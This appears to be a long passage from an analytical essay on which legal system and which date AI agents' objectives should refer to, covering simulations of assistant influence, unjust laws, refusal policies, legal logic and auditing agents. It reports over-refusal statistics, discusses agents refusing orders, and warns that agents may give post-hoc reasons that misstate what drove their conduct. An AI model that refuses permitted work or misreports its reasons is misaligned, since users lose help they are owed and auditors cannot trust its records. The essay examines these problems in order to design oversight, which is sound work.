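The user may not notice any of this. The distance between the user and the assistant is v/λ = 0.2 whether α is 0 or 0.1, because the assistant holds the user back along with itself. In the model, people use an assistant with probability exp(−γ(V−M)²), which falls as this distance grows. At the paper's default of γ = 5, the probability is about 82 per cent in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, since users judge the assistant by its agreement with them, even when both are out of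 date.

Another simulation used 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, whose values had 60 dimensions. As influence (α) increased, users fell further behind the drifting conditions and benefited less from their choices. After a sudden change in conditions, recovery took longest when influence was strong and learning (λ) was slow, roughly when α exceeded 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one run with an extreme change, users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new conditions and kept using their assistants heavily.

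An extension comes closer to law. Institutions now respond to what people value, at a rate κ, in addition to outside pressures that would by themselves move conditions by v₀ per step. The steady speed of change becomes:

v = v₀ / (1 + (κ/w)(1+α/λ))

With v₀ = 0.01, κ = 0.1 and the other values as before, conditions change by 0.005 per step without the assistants' influence and by 0.0025 with α = 0.1. Assistants slow their users, who then slow the institutions. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. Similarly, if all the purchasing agents in a trade followed the customs of 2026, the trade could still have many of those customs in 2040, partly because the agents kept practising them.

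In another extension, a developer builds one fixed set of values into every assistant. Suppose two groups that do not influence each other would settle at +1 and −1 by themselves. If the fixed values lie at 0 and influence the assistant as strongly as the user does, the formula gives +0.67 and −0.67 for w = α = 0.1. The fixed values make the groups more alike, although nobody told the assistants to persuade anyone.

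These results follow from the model's assumptions and do not measure how large the effects are in real life. The assistant in the main model can only pull people towards their own past, so it is no surprise that more influence means more delay. A real assistant might tell its user about a new law sooner than the user would otherwise have heard of it. There is some evidence that AI can change minds. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, with effects lasting at least two months. But the experiment does not establish that everyday assistants keep their users' values from changing.

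The model also treats every change in conditions as one that people should adapt to. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish useful changes from harmful ones, such as an erosion of human rights, and that attachment to older values may protect people when the change is harmful. A fixed reference's delay in adapting looks like a defect after a good reform, but it would be the main benefit after a coup.

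### Dated versions and reviewed updates

A designer can combine fixed and moving references by giving the rules version numbers. The objective might cite "purchasing rules, version of 1 January 2026". When the law changes, a lawyer drafts a new version, engineers repeat their tests and the principal approves the switch. The agent records which version it used for each act, so an auditor can check which rules applied. Someone who captures the legislature or floods the internet with false evidence of a custom must still get past the reviewers to change the agent's behaviour.

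The main drawback is delay. California's tax code shows how long a review can take when nobody has to finish it. A company's private definition of a word can wait for review, but a new legal prohibition cannot, because courts will not excuse a company because its lawyer had not yet approved the updated version.

A better rule is to apply a change immediately if it calls for more caution, and otherwise hold it for review. If New York began to require everyone's consent to recorded calls, the agent would start asking for it immediately. When the Illinois court struck down the state's statute, the agent would have kept asking until someone had checked what the decision allowed.

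Which changes call for more caution depends on the objective. Suppose a court decides that a thumbs-up emoji can accept a contract between strangers. An agent told not to commit its principal should stop sending the emoji that day, but an agent told to obtain acceptances should not yet rely on receiving one. But this approach gives little protection against a government that takes control of the rules to forbid things, and restrictions can accumulate if reviewers never lift old ones. An expiry date on each version would force the principal to review it.

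Tomašev and colleagues propose a more automatic remedy, in which the assistant's influence weakens when its user falls behind current conditions and returns once the user has caught up. In their simulation, this released users after a sudden change. It worked better when the assistant also learned faster during the change, since otherwise its old picture pulled users back afterwards. But the mechanism depends on measuring the distance between V and E, so somebody has to know which values suit the new conditions. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals. An official gazette is a fairly good signal for statutes, but finding out the current rule for customs and manners may take most of the effort.

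A designer can also limit how much an agent learns from its own effects. An agent that infers a trade's custom from past deals could use only those in which people made the decisions, leaving out its own deals and those between other agents. This resembles Carroll and colleagues' "natural shifts" objective and has a similar weakness. As agents take over more of a trade, fewer human deals remain, and the people making them may already imitate the agents.

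Human review depends on where reviewers get their information. In a further extension of the model by Tomašev and colleagues, users see part of the world only through their assistant. If half of what they see comes from the assistant's outdated picture, the lag in the earlier example rises from 0.3 to 0.8. A company that relies on its agent to report changes in the law has the same problem, because an agent with an outdated version of the law may report that there is nothing to review. The lawyer who approves new versions should have another source, such as a subscription to the official gazette.

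## When local rules are unjust

An agent can identify the right legal system and the right date and still find a deeply unjust rule. In November 1941 a German decree stripped Jews living abroad of their nationality and confiscated their property. German officials applied it, so a Jewish refugee from Germany living in London in 1942 was not a German national under German law. Few people today would conclude that anyone had a duty to help enforce the decree.

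Whether a convention system has authority over an agent merely because it is in force is a moral question. If it does, the agent should comply with even an unjust decree wherever it applies. If authority requires more, such as a fair legislative process or a minimum of justice, somebody has to decide which rules qualify.

### Recognising a rule without adopting its aim

An agent can use a rule as evidence of what an act counts as, or as a reason to act. Suppose a charity in 1942 had used an agent to help refugees plan their journeys. The agent would have needed to know about the decree, because German consulates would no longer have renewed the refugees' passports, but it would have had no reason to help Germany seize their houses.

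CountsAs(e, Y, s, t) expresses only how system s classifies an event. The claim that the agent ought to do what s requires is a separate premise that needs its own justification.

*Law-Following AI* suggests that agents should imitate what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view. Someone who takes this view treats rules as a standard for conduct and not just as threats of punishment, but need not think them morally legitimate. An agent with this disposition would be more reliable than one that obeys only when its principal might get caught. But if it had treated the 1941 decree as binding, it would have processed confiscations as diligently as routine administrative work.

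### When courts refuse to apply foreign law

Courts sometimes have to decide whether to apply an unjust foreign law. Under Article 21 of Rome I, a court can refuse to apply a provision of the governing law only if the result would be "manifestly incompatible" with the public policy of the court's own country. Because this exception depends on the result in the particular case, an English court could, for example, uphold a man's guarantee under a foreign statute that let only men guarantee debts.

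English judges considered the 1941 decree in *Oppenheimer v Cattermole* (1976). Oppenheimer, who had taught at a Jewish orphanage in Bavaria, fled to England in 1939 and became British in 1948. He later received German pensions, which a treaty exempted from British tax if he was also still German. Lord Cross, with the support of most of his colleagues, wrote that the decree violated human rights so gravely that English courts should not recognise it as law at all. Lord Pearson disagreed. He thought a government in full control of a country could effectively end a person's nationality, however wicked that government was.

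Oppenheimer lost anyway, because German law after the war did not treat people in his position as German unless they returned or applied. Ignoring an unjust law does not always help its victims either. In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte L* (1945), an English court refused to give effect to the same decree in wartime, so a refugee whom Germany had stripped of his nationality remained an enemy alien whom the government could detain.

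*Kuwait Airways v Iraqi Airways* (2002) extended the exception beyond human rights. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq took ten aircraft from Kuwait Airways and passed a resolution giving them to its own airline. The House of Lords disregarded the resolution because it was part of a flagrant breach of international law. But the judges applied the rest of the relevant Iraqi law, including its test of causation. Under that test, Kuwait Airways recovered nothing for four aircraft that coalition bombing had destroyed. An agent could similarly disregard one rule of a system and keep using the others.

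Lord Nicholls said in that case that courts should use this power "exceptionally and with the utmost circumspection". If judges rejected every foreign rule they disliked, choice-of-law rules would have little point. The same contract could be valid in one country and invalid in another, and claimants would look for a court that shared their prejudices. Judges also usually know less about a foreign society than its own legislators do.

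For similar reasons, courts do not reject a law merely because a brutal government made it. In *Re Helbert Wagg*, the English court accepted the Nazi government's 1933 law on foreign debts because it regarded the law as a genuine attempt to protect the currency.

### Radbruch's formula

Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher and former justice minister, lost his professorship when the Nazis took power. In 1946 he proposed a test for unjust statutes, now known as Radbruch's formula:

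1. A statute that the state has properly enacted and enforces normally prevails, even if it is unjust.
2. If its conflict with justice becomes intolerable, the statute must give way to justice.
3. If its makers deliberately rejected equality, which Radbruch considered the core of justice, it is not law at all.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took this approach in 1968 when it held that the 1941 decree had been void from the start. In the 1990s, German courts relied partly on the formula to convict East German border guards who had shot people trying to escape.

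Hart argued in 1958 that it is more honest to call a gravely unjust statute law, and add that it is too evil to obey, than to deny that it is law. His approach suits an agent better. If an agent told a refugee that a decree was not law, the refugee could break it and be arrested by police who still enforce it. Under Hart's approach, the agent reports the law accurately and logs any refusal to follow it as a separate decision that somebody can review.

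Radbruch's order of priority is still useful because it makes compliance the normal case and sets a high threshold for exceptions. But deciding whether a law is "intolerable" takes judgment, which is easy for the 1941 decree but may be harder for a tax that ruins small farmers.

### Limiting the claim to legitimate law

Kolt and colleagues' case for legal alignment concerns rules from legitimate institutions in democratic societies. They say a robustly aligned AI system will clearly not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about extractive tax laws that harm most of the population, or laws that mainly harm a minority with too little political power to change them. They also warn that an agent that chooses which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law and eventually the rule of law. One response they suggest is to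 align AI systems with international human rights, including where domestic law violates those rights.

*Law-Following AI* limits its claim about the law's legitimacy to republics. Its research agenda includes how to keep authoritarian governments from using law-following agents for repression. In an autocracy, such an agent could block acts of resistance or report dissidents. The article calls this "rule by law", as opposed to the rule of law.

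The article also describes how a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse to cooperate. Agents could weaken this safeguard. An agent that puts the law above its boss's orders would preserve it as long as the law forbids what the dictator wants, but would obey once the dictator has rewritten the law.

A condition of legitimacy is therefore necessary, but applying it to whole governments would be too crude, because democracies have passed cruel laws and dictatorships have ordinary rules about contracts and traffic lights. Courts examine the particular rule and its result, and an agent should do the same, although this takes more work than keeping a list of approved countries.

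Critics at the workshop Lawfare reports on raised problems that apply even to legitimate laws. People often resent perfect enforcement, even of traffic laws they approve of. A law-following agent also requires choices about interpretation and values, which it then carries out automatically and on a large scale. Some participants worried that giving agents legal duties would deflect attention from their developers.

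Perfect enforcement is more dangerous when the law is unjust, because a clerk can no longer soften the law's effects by losing a file. Both proposals partly accommodate this concern. Kolt and colleagues accept that people's ability to resist law is valuable. *Law-Following AI* states that legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to evolve, and does not rule out moral reasoning by agents.

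### What developers' documents say

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on whether current law requires them, which gives it a reason to refuse some lawful orders. Kolt and colleagues note that Anthropic's original constitution used principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 2026 version no longer includes them.

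In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI ruled out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. Its position on censorship was weaker. OpenAI promised that adapting its consumer products to a country would not override the Spec's more important rules, except where needed to comply with the law. It also promised to disclose such changes, but a user in a country with strict censorship might learn that the law had changed the model's answers and still be unable to get the original ones.

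The terms "persecution" and "illegitimate" do not settle every case. Police might request a person's address to investigate fraud or to silence a critic, and the two requests may look identical.

### An order to name a dissident

In 2004 Yahoo's Chinese operation gave the authorities information that helped identify Shi Tao, a journalist. He had used his email account to send a foreign website the government's instructions to the press. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison, and Yahoo said it had to follow Chinese law.

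Suppose a company in Dublin runs a discussion forum and uses an AI agent to handle requests for user data. The agent is told to "disclose only what you may lawfully disclose". Police in an imaginary country, D, send an order for the name behind an account that mocked the president. The order is valid under D's law, the user lives in D, and the company has three moderators there.

| View | Rules that define "lawfully" | Likely result |
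|---|---|---|
| Law of the place the act affects | D's law, unless a court elsewhere refuses to give it effect | Disclosure in D; good grounds to refuse in Ireland |
| Principal's choice | Whichever law the company names | Whatever the company prefers |
| Community practice | The practice of D's officials, or of the forum's users | Disclosure or refusal, depending on the community |
| Shared minimum | Human rights treaties | Probably refusal |

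Following the law of the place affected usually seems to protect the affected person, but here it exposes that person to the government they criticised. The public-policy exception helps only in a court outside D, because a court in D would apply D's own public policy and enforce the order. Irish courts also generally do not enforce other countries' criminal laws, and EU data protection law does not treat a foreign order alone as sufficient grounds for sending personal data abroad.

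If the company decides, the user's safety depends on how much the company values its business in D. The limit suggested earlier was that a principal's choice should not remove an affected person's legal rights. That limit does not protect the user if D's law gives them no right to anonymity.

The forum's users probably regard revealing a name as a betrayal, while D's officials expect it. An agent that learned norms by observing who gets punished could easily side with the officials, because the police punish people more visibly than forum users do.

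The best starting point is a shared minimum. More than 170 countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free expression and privacy. It permits restrictions on expression that are necessary for purposes such as national security, and D would probably claim that this restriction qualifies. But the UN committee that monitors the covenant has said that heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism, so D's argument would be weak. The agent would still have to establish that the order was about the joke and not a real crime.

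### Declining without breaking the law

Under one compromise, an agent may refuse to help enforce an unjust law but may not actively break local law. The forum's agent may pass the order to a company lawyer instead of looking up the name, but it may not delete the account records or give the police a false name.

This limits the damage from mistakes. If the order turns out to concern a kidnapping, the lawyer can still answer it after a short delay, but nobody could restore deleted records. Anthropic's constitution similarly lets Claude act as a conscientious objector but rules out deception and sabotage, and says refusals should aim at non-participation rather than steering the outcome.

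However, declining can be unlawful. If D's law requires an answer within seven days, silence after that counts as obstruction, and the agent cannot follow the rule "Decline, but never break the law." The compromise works better as a rule about physical acts, under which the agent withholds its own work but does nothing to stop others from complying. A designer who adopts this version should admit that it permits some lawbreaking.

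The order is addressed to the company, so an agent that passes it on promptly leaves the company free to comply, challenge the order or refuse. A human should make that decision, partly because D could arrest the three moderators. But if no human handles such orders any more, the agent's refusal becomes a veto, and it protects nobody if the company can switch to a more compliant agent.

Declining can also harm the victims of an unjust law. If the dissident asks an agent how to get round D's censorship, an agent that refuses avoids taking part in lawbreaking but leaves the dissident without help. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied requests of this kind. They used a language model to generate 1,290 cases in which a user wants to evade a rule. Most of the rules were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception, and the rest were fair rules for comparison.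 They then collected answers from 18 model configurations.

| Requests | Share in which models gave usable help |
|---|---|
| Evading a fair rule | 4.2% |
| Evading any of the defective rules | 24.6% |
| Evading a rule from an illegitimate authority | 32.9% |

In 57.5 per cent of the cases with defective rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, but they usually still didn't help. The need for dangerous information doesn't explain all of these refusals, since the models also refused 59.6 per cent of the requests that required none. Two models received the same request from a journalist under authoritarian censorship, and only one gave practical advice.

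In these figures, an answer counts as a refusal if it offers sympathy or suggests legal channels but gives no way around the rule. Some users would find such an answer useful. Pattison and colleagues also kept only cases where the injustice was obvious. They tested advice to users, so the results do not show how an agent would respond to a police order.

Making models more willing to help is not enough. Grok-4 helped with the highest share of requests about defective rules, 58 per cent, but it also helped with 33.5 per cent of requests about fair rules. A designer therefore needs separate policies for refusing to enforce a law and for advising people who want to evade it, and the agent must judge the law to apply either policy.

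### The developer as judge

If an agent may refuse to enforce unjust laws, its developer has to decide, at least in outline, which laws are unjust. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, would then be judging the laws of countries where nobody elected them. This exception makes the agent's behavior depend again on the values of developers, whom *Law-Following AI* describes as a very narrow slice of the world's population.

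A developer also judges with fewer safeguards than a court. The House of Lords heard both airlines before it disregarded Iraq's resolution, and it published its reasons. A developer can write a rule that decides thousands of cases in advance, without hearing from the government or the dissident.

A developer that has its agents obey every law in force is still making a judgment, because those agents will serve whoever controls the legislature, including someone who recently seized it.

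The developer can reduce its influence by using standards it did not write. If D has ratified the covenant, an agent that refuses to identify the president's critic is holding D to a promise D made. The developer could also publish the kinds of orders its agents refuse, record the reason for each refusal and let an outside panel review disputed cases. Somebody still has to interpret the covenant, so these measures don't remove the objection, but they make the developer's judgements easier to challenge.

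They also support a higher threshold for agents than for courts. An agent could refuse only in cases as clear as the 1941 decree and refer doubtful ones to a person. Whether the order from D is clear enough to refuse depends on what D does to people who mock its president. If they usually pay a small fine, the agent should probably leave the decision to the company's lawyer, but if they disappear, it should refuse to look up the name.

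## Writing the reference down and checking it from observed behaviour

Once a designer has decided which rules an objective refers to, and as of what date, the agent needs that decision in a form it can apply, and an auditor later needs to check whether the agent applied it. Logicians have worked on notation for such decisions since the 1990s. Checking the agent's behaviour is harder, because agents that follow different rules can behave identically for months.

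### Counts-as rules as formulas

In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned Searle's "X counts as Y in context C" into a formula of logic:

A ⇒ₛ B

It means that A counts as B in institution s. Another symbol, Dₛ, marks what is official in s, and the two combine in this inference:

(A ⇒ₛ B) → (A → DₛB)

For example, a typed name under an emailed guarantee counts as a signature in England. If a director types her name, the guarantee is officially signed in England. The English rule doesn't determine whether it is signed in Germany, so the two countries can classify her act differently without contradiction. The formula also describes the power to produce an official result. Raising a hand at an auction is only an attempt to bid until the auction's rules make it a bid.

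Davide Grossi and co-authors later treated a context as a set of possible situations. They wrote [c](A → B) when A implies B in every situation that belongs to context c. To pick out real conventions, they added that the implication must fail somewhere else:

[c](A → B) ∧ ¬[u](A → B)

Here u covers all situations. A typed name is text in all of them, so its being text is not a convention, but it is a signature only under some laws.

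This version handles exceptions badly. If A implies B throughout c, then A and any further fact also imply B. So a typed name would count as the director's signature even if a forger typed it, unless the designer wrote that exception into A. Legal logicians therefore often use defeasible rules, which normally hold but give way to a stronger rule or a new fact.

It helps to store the objective separately from the counts-as rules, whatever the logic. A norm such as must((buyer, pay, seller)), in the notation of Tomic and colleagues, can then stay the same at every index, and an engineer replaces only its grounding in physical behaviour.

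A designer can also check a set of rules for conflicts before deployment. King built software that tests whether lower-level rules, such as national data retention regulations, can produce results that violate higher-level ones, such as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If they can, the software searches for the smallest changes to the counts-as rules that would remove the violation. A company could test its purchasing rules against a statute this way if somebody first translated both into formulas.

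### Choosing a legal system by priority

A counts-as formula includes the variable s but does not specify its value. *The Modular Logic of Private International Law* (Dung and Sartor, 2011) models how courts determine that value. In their model, each legal system is a separate module of rules. Rules on jurisdiction select the court, and choice-of-law rules select the module that court applies. They suggested that the same model could govern software agents from differently regulated virtual societies without a central regulator.

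Rotolo and Sartor (2024), in *Logical Models for Private International Law*, explain the approach with an Italian company that fails to deliver goods to a British one. The contract chooses US law, and the case goes to an Italian court. Slightly shortened, the two relevant rules are:

- n₁: GoodFaith, Fail ⇒ITA ¬Liable
- n₂: Party, Fail ⇒USA Liable

The label after the arrow gives the legal system. In this simplified picture, Italian law excuses a company that tried in good faith to perform, and US law does not. If both rules were in one database without a ranking, a cautious program would conclude nothing. The contract's choice of US law ranks the US rule above the Italian one (n₂ > n₁), so the Italian court finds the company liable.

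In Dung and Sartor's account, the two rules never conflict, because the judge uses only one module. Rotolo and Sartor think this is too simple. For instance, an Italian judge who applies US law cannot ignore the Italian constitution, which might protect a public official who acted in good faith. They suggest that a program should draw no conclusion in such a case. That would be a good time for an agent to ask its principal.

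The same notation fits the German provider's £40,000 letter to the English company:

- g: Letter, NoObjection ⇒GER Committed
- e: NoObjection ⇒ENG ¬Committed

Rule g applies only if the conditions for German confirmation letters are met. Under Rome I, g takes priority over e because the provider is based in Germany. That order reverses if the company invokes Article 10(2) and the court finds it unreasonable to judge the company's silence by German law. A designer can write that exception down, but no formula determines whether this would be unreasonable for a company that has bought from Germany three times before.

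Choosing the right legal system doesn't settle how to interpret its words. Rotolo and Sartor describe an Italian court that had to apply a Cameroonian time limit to a paternity claim. The limit ran from the date the alleged father stopped taking part in the child's *entretien*, or support. Cameroonian and Italian lawyers might read that word differently, and Cameroonian law itself allowed more than one reading.

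*Arg-tuProlog* (Calegari, Contissa and colleagues, 2020) turned the modular model into working software. Its example has one module each for the EU's Brussels Regulation on jurisdiction, Italian law and Bulgarian law. A single command, call_module, sends a question from one module to another. The defendant, Marius, lives in Rome. When his business is also in Rome, the program assigns the case to the court there. When his business is in Sofia instead, the program returns the courts in both cities, exposing the conflict.

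The example also shows that a program can reason perfectly from rules that its programmers have oversimplified. For a defendant who lives in the EU, the actual regulation mostly supplies its own rules and does not refer the court to national ones.

### Adding the date

Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, give every rule two dates. In slightly altered notation:

r(f) @ v

This stands for the content of rule r at date f, according to the version of the law that existed at date v. In CountsAs(e, Y, s, t), v corresponds to t, while f is usually the date of the event e.

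In their tax example, from 1 January, anyone whose income exceeds $100,000 by the 31st owes a top rate of 50 per cent, which the tax office computes on 28 February. On 15 February the legislature cuts the rate to 30 per cent. An employee who passed the threshold on 4 January gets a rate of 50 per cent if she files on 20 January and 30 per cent if she files after the change. An agent that worked out her tax in January and stored the result would be wrong a month later, although her income had not changed.

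Two dates also distinguish repeal from annulment. In March 2014, for example, a court struck down the Illinois ban on secretly recording calls. Whether a law was repealed or annulled matters only in the middle row of this table.

| Expression | After the annulment | If the legislature had repealed the ban instead |
|---|---|---|
| r(June 2013) @ June 2013 | Recording is a crime | Recording is a crime |
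| r(June 2013) @ June 2014 | No valid ban | Recording was a crime |
| r(June 2014) @ June 2014 | No ban | No ban |

Governatori and Rotolo model such changes with meta-rules, whose conclusions are themselves rules. Changing one rule can undo another. King, Dignum and Jonker imagine a monarch who enacts a law that all fences must be white. Parliament then retroactively repeals the monarch's power to make laws, which undoes the fence law too. An agent that tracked only amendments to the fence law would miss this.

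LegalRuleML is a standard format for writing legal rules so that computers can process them. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, list three kinds of time that it records: when a rule is in force, when it has efficacy, meaning that it can produce effects, and when it applies. The German change to the form of office leases shows why one date is not enough. An entry for it could read:

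- Rule: readable text that names its sender is enough to bind both sides for the lease's full term
- In force: from 1 January 2025
- Effective for new leases: from 1 January 2025
- Effective for older leases: from 1 January 2026

Models do not yet reliably do the work needed to keep such entries current. Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models had to update a statute's text by following an amending act's instructions. The models got the text exactly right for 50 per cent of single amendments and 21 per cent of chains of amendments.

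### A British car on American roads

*Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to a self-driving car that complies with UK rules, but whose manufacturer wants to sell it in the United States. The paper uses non-monotonic reasoning, in which a program can withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new. The program builds arguments from both countries' rules and works out which to accept.

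Each rule carries two numbers. The country label is 1 for the UK and 2 for the US. The force label runs from 4 for a duty or a ban, through 3 for something desirable and 2 for a recommendation, to 1 for a permission. For example, the UK's ban on turning at a red light becomes:

¬Turn(AV, RedLight) · 1 · 4

The program settles conflicts as follows:

1. It finds pairs of arguments with opposite conclusions, such as "drive on the left" and "do not drive on the left".
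2. It compares their force labels. An argument with a lower label can't defeat one with a higher label.
3. If the force labels are equal, it compares the country labels, and the country where the car will drive wins.

| Matter | UK rule | US rule | Result for a car going to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | Left (4) | Right (4) | Right, because the force is equal and the US is the target |
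| Turning at a red light | Banned (4) | Allowed (1) | No turn, because 4 beats 1 |
| Headlights in poor daytime visibility | Recommended (2) | Mandatory in some states (4) | On, since the rules do not conflict |
| Energy-absorbing front hood | Required (4) | None | Kept, unless the designer aligns fully with US law |

Yu and colleagues compare force before country to avoid the more severe penalties. But a British ban carries no penalty on an American road. Obeying the ban at a red light is harmless, because the car doesn't have to use a US permission and loses only a little time by waiting. However, if UK law required something that US law merely advised against, the same ordering would make the car follow UK law in the United States, which is a wrong-index error built into the priorities. If the program compared countries first, US law would take priority in every conflict.

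The labels can support other policies. Under "Minimal Adjustment", the designer adopts the higher-priority rules and keeps the parts of the original design that do not conflict with them. Under "Maximum Consistency", the design aligns fully with one country. "Caution First" keeps every non-conflicting requirement from both countries, much like the strategy of complying with all relevant systems at once. Someone still has to choose a policy, but the labels let a reviewer trace each result to that choice.

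The paper works through one small example with hand-written rules and treats "the US" as one system even where states differ. It reports no tests on a vehicle or with designers.

### Why ordinary cases reveal so little

Few agents run on formulas like these. An agent built on a language model has learned much of its behaviour from examples, so the auditor can't just look up its index.

Suppose an English company uses two purchasing agents, one that has learned "follow English rules" and another that has learned "follow the governing law". When the supplier, the work and everything else are in England, English law governs, so the two agents do the same thing. Even a perfect record on such cases is therefore no evidence about which rule an agent has learned.

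Suppose further that 2 per cent of the company's cases cross a border, and that English law and the governing law give different answers in 10 per cent of those. An auditor who draws cases at random can calculate how many to check:

1. The share of cases that separate the two agents is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or one in 500.
2. The chance that n random cases include none of these is 0.998ⁿ.
3. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one, 0.998ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.998 ≈ 1,497.

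With 100 cases, the chance of seeing even one that distinguishes the two agents is only 18 per cent. If a lawyer needs twenty minutes to work out the right answer to each case, 1,500 cases take 500 hours, nearly all of it spent on cases that both agents would pass. Even then, the auditor may have only one informative case, and the agent might have got it right or wrong by accident.

### Changing only the place or the date

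An auditor can do much better by writing the informative cases. The auditor takes one case, changes a single fact that a choice-of-law rule depends on, and checks whether the agent's conduct changes when it should.

A good test is a case in which a customer posts an acceptance of an offer for repair services, the letter never arrives, and the agent later sees proof of posting. Under English law there is generally a contract, but under German law there is none. The table adds a third rule that an agent might have learned.

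| Case | "Follow English rules" | "Follow the other party's law" | "Follow the governing law" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The English company buys from an English provider | Contract | Contract | Contract |
| The English company buys from a German provider | Contract | No contract | No contract |
| The English company provides the service to a German customer | Contract | No contract | Contract |

The provider's law governs services, which explains the last row. A company that only buys services would never see this row in its own logs, so "follow the other party's law" would look correct until the company started selling them.

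Pairs of cases can also differ only in their dates. Suppose the provider is Japanese and its offer sets no deadline. Under Japanese law, there is a contract if the offer and the lost acceptance both date from March 2020, but not if both date from May 2020, because the reform took effect in April. An agent that applies today's law to every case would answer "no contract" both times.

A good set of tests also includes changes that should make no difference. Moving the agent's servers from Ireland to Finland should not affect whether a contract exists. If the agent's answer changes, it may be reacting to any mention of a foreign country.

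Shah and colleagues used such controls to study language models that judge whether another model's answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. They paired each wrong answer with a control that differed only in the date of the question, which they set before the replacement so that the citation was correct. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation whatever the date, so it would have seemed an excellent detector without the controls.

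Paired tests can distinguish only between rules the auditor has thought of. An agent might follow the governing law except in contracts above £1 million, and no pair in the table would expose this. Random cases can help reveal unexpected behaviour and estimate how often an error would occur in practice. The auditor should also check what the agent does, such as whether it hires another provider, not just how it answers a legal question. A language model's output varies, so each case needs several runs.

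### What to record for a later check

Tests before deployment do not establish which rule an agent used on a particular day. For that, the agent has to keep a record as it acts. An entry for the German provider's letter could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Letter received on 1 September 2026, with all earlier messages; no reply by 15 September |
| System assumed | German law on whether silence binds the company; English law as a possible defence |
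| Version date | Law as of 1 September 2026, consulted the same day |
| Source | Saved copies of the code sections and court decisions used |
| Reason for the choice | The provider's central administration is in Germany; an English court would apply Articles 4 and 10 of Rome I |

The event field should contain a physical description of what happened. If the agent logs "no contract concluded", it has already applied an index, and an auditor who thinks another law governs cannot redo the analysis. Designers also need to provide an entry for silence, because most software logs only what a program sends, and a decision not to answer would otherwise leave no trace.

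The version date and the date of the event can differ, as they do in Governatori and Rotolo's notation, so the record needs both. Saved copies matter because web pages change. For example, a link to "the Civil Code" leads to whatever text is current when somebody clicks it.

The reason should list the facts that determined the choice of system, including the court the agent had in mind. If it turns out that the provider made the deal through its London office, the auditor can see at once which conclusion fails.

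With these fields, an auditor can tell different mistakes apart. Suppose the agent did nothing because it believed that silence could not bind the company. If its entry names English law, the agent made a wrong-index error and needs better choice-of-law rules. If the entry names German law, the agent chose the right system but got the rule on confirmation letters wrong, so it needs a better source on German law.

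Companies may want to use language models to check these entries, since an agent can produce thousands a day, but an experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests caution. They gave language-model judges the titles, dates and summaries of two internet standards, one of which had replaced the other, and asked whether an answer citing the older one was correct. In some runs, they also included a line from an amendment record after deleting the replacement from it, so that the older standard appeared to be in force.

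| Judge | Faults caught from the texts alone | Faults caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges had the same texts in both columns, so the extra line made them perform worse. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but also brought back false alarms. The test covered technical standards, not statutes, and newer models may do better. Even so, a judge, like a human reviewer, needs a version history from outside the agent's own database.

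### Why a stated reason is not proof

When an agent built on a language model writes "German law governs because the provider is in Germany", the model may have produced that sentence because such sentences usually accompany similar decisions, and something else may have determined what the agent did. In Deeks and Hollis's experiments on customary international law, models described the correct method but had used a different one.

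A reason can also be accurate but uninformative. In a purely English case, an agent that always follows English rules and one that follows whichever law governs the deal can both truthfully write "English law applies". If the agent writes its reason after it knows how the deal turned out, it can also pick whichever law makes its conduct look best. The agent should therefore record its reason before the outcome is known, in a log it cannot edit.

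The auditor can test a stated reason by replaying the case with the fact it relies on changed. If the agent claims to have applied German law because of the provider's location, the auditor changes that location to Manchester. An agent that still treats silence as binding was probably not acting on the reason it gave. It may object to every letter with a large figure in it, which would be sensible but is a different rule. Such a replay requires the company to keep the model version and the agent's instructions as well as the record.

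Rule-based programs have an advantage here. Arg-tuProlog, for example, derives its answer from the rules in its modules, so the derivation shows which rules produced the answer. The advantage shrinks if a language model supplies the facts or decides whether to act on the result. An agent could run the program, store a correct derivation under German law, and then ignore it when writing an email.

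### Proposals for legal records of agents' acts

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that existing technical protocols for agents can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or under what legal authority it acted. A log could therefore be complete by today's technical standards and still lack most of the fields in the table above.

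The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register AI systems and data as legal objects, each tied to at least one legally responsible person or organisation. Machine-readable legal instruments, cryptographically linked to these objects, would govern what an agent may do, and software would evaluate them while the agent runs. The design also includes governance records and a way to revoke an agent's authority.

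An instrument can include a "legal context clause", which brings in the legislation, regulation and court decisions applicable to each act, "as in force at the time of the act". This reference moves with the law but has a clear date, which many instructions to agents lack. The clause still needs a choice-of-law rule to determine which law is "applicable". An evaluation at the time of the act also cannot account for a later annulment like the one in Illinois, so the system would have to keep the version of the law it had used.

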